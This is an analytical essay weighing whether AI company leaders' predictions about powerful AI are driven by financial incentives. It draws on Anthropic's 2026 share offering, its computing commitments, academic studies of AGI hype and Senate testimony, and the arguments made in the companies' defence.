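The SEC does not certify what companies write, either. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". But SEC staff can ask a company to support its claims or explain its risks more fully (National Law Review, *Anthropic’s S-1*, 2026), which nobody does for claims made on a podcast.

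Now that its shares trade publicly, Anthropic can use the 1995 law's protection for new forecasts. But it also has many more shareholders who might sue if the stock price falls after one of Amodei's predictions fails.

### The November share sale

On 18 November Anthropic priced its initial public offering at $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed. Buyers took 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, a record for an initial public offering, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Anthropic received about $79.4 billion of that before fees. It also sold $26 billion of shares privately to business partners, bringing the total to $107.3 billion. The price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, counting staff share options and similar rights. The shares closed 17% higher at $97.17 on the first day of trading.

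WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the seven founders sold more than 23 million shares. At $83 each, those shares come to nearly $2 billion. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that Amodei was worth $19.8 billion at the offer price. If nearly all of that was in Anthropic shares, a 1% change in the share price would change his wealth by almost $200 million. He wrote in January that all the founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The pledge makes greed a weaker explanation for such statements, but a founder who plans to give the money away may still want the company to grow.

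The company's spending gives it a larger motive. In November Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). If revenue stayed at October's rate of $81 billion a year, the payments due that year would take about 87% of it, before salaries and other costs. The contracts are good evidence that Anthropic's leaders at least expect demand for AI to grow very fast, since a company would hardly sign them otherwise. But they also leave Anthropic dependent on investors who share that belief.

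### Two academic accounts of the promises

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that promises of AGI last so long because nobody can check them now. Hype about a product usually ends when people try the product and find out what it can do. "Deep hype" is a promise to transform civilisation at some vague point in the future, so it can keep attracting money and attention for years.

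Belsunces Gonçalves examined statements and documents from leading figures in AGI and found two kinds of uncertainty in them. The first is about the technology itself, such as what AGI is, what it is for and when it will arrive. The second is about its effects, such as those on the economy, relations between countries and human survival. He argues that companies fill these gaps with "sociotechnical fictions", imagined futures that people take seriously because they come from scientists and engineers. Venture capitalists then fund the pursuit of these futures, which makes them seem more likely. He concludes that this cycle makes regulation look obsolete and puts private companies in charge of decisions that belong to the public.

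Belsunces Gonçalves notes that a vague promise is easier to revise after a disappointment than a narrow one, which matches Sam Altman's shift from talking about AGI to talking about superintelligence. But the theory fits Amodei's forecast about code badly, because the forecast was specific enough for critics to check.

The paper is a work of theory based on selected statements, so it also can't show how common such claims are or what the speakers privately believed. It assumes that AGI lacks "technical feasibility", which is one of the main points in dispute. Venture capital can't fully explain the claims, because Google pays for much of its AI research with advertising profits. Several of the people the paper would describe as hostile to regulation have asked for more regulation.

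In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied what happened when such claims reached lawmakers. She analysed six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She recorded who had testified, then examined how people used stories about AI's past, present and future to argue for particular rules.

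Leach found that the speakers overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. They used their accounts of AI to support some kinds of regulation and to make others seem unworkable or even "anti-American". This suggests that forecasts can bring a company influence as well as money, because a senator who believes a company's forecast may also accept its view of which policies are sensible.

Her study can't show how much influence the companies gained, because witnesses may repeat what senators already believe, and Congress did not pass a general AI law after the hearings. It covers only one subcommittee, whose hearings ended before nearly all the forecasts about code were made. The last hearing also featured former insiders who criticised the companies. One of them, William Saunders, had resigned from OpenAI and warned that AGI might be only a few years away, so predicting that AGI is near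 could help the industry's critics as well as its leaders.

### Replies to the argument from incentives

Defenders of the companies point out that warnings harm the companies that issue them. Anthropic's worst conflict with the government began when it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, including domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September.

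This is strong evidence that Anthropic will give up business for some of its principles. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because the company lost the government's business by restricting how customers could use its models, not by predicting when powerful AI would arrive. The State of AI makes a more relevant point, that no underwriter wants a client's staff to talk about extinction just before a share sale. That is probably true, but the shares still sold above the proposed range. Investors may have ignored the warnings or taken them as a sign of how powerful the product was.

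Amodei has defended his record in similar terms. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode listed conduct that he thought was at odds with Anthropic's image, including $500 billion in computing deals and heavy spending on AI that speeds up AI research. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, another post by Mowshowitz, reports that Amodei replied by citing the delay of the Mythos model, strict filters on biology, support for a California safety law, and a refusal to sell to Chinese companies. Mowshowitz agreed that these choices had cost Anthropic a substantial amount. The computing deals and research spending are reasons to doubt how much Anthropic fears the technology, but they are also what one would expect if the company believes powerful AI is close.

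Another reply is that some people hold similar views without a financial motive. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let former employees keep their shares, but he did not know it would when he refused. Since then, his forecasts of when AI will be able to automate research have been as early as those of many executives.

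Forecasters outside the companies are not entirely independent of them, however. Many know one another and the companies' staff, and they rely heavily on data from the companies. Some also attract readers and donations by warning that time is short. Many other people who own no shares in the companies disagree with them, including most of the academics in the AAAI survey and the forecasters whose median for AGI is around 2050. Kokotajlo's example shows only that an executive could be sincere.

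The companies' defenders also doubt that a business that only wanted to promote itself would call for slower progress, as Amodei did in September. The call carries some risk, because investors don't usually want a fast-growing company to slow down. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own and will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. An industry-wide slowdown would hurt the leaders less than slowing down alone, and may even protect their position.

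Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* (2026) notes that in 2023, when Anthropic was worth about $4 billion, it committed to pausing development if its models outran its safety measures. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, the month it raised money at a valuation of $380 billion. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, argued that it made no sense to stop alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Tech Trenches found his reasoning sound and did not claim that the valuation had caused the change, but it found it worrying that the promise lasted only until it became a disadvantage.

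METR's report on Anthropic's faster progress came out less than two weeks before the company priced its shares. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said Anthropic had removed details about what drove the speed-up because they were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Both reasons are believable, but a company that cared only about its share price could have given them too. OpenAI made a more definite sacrifice when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, because it held back a product without waiting for competitors to do the same.
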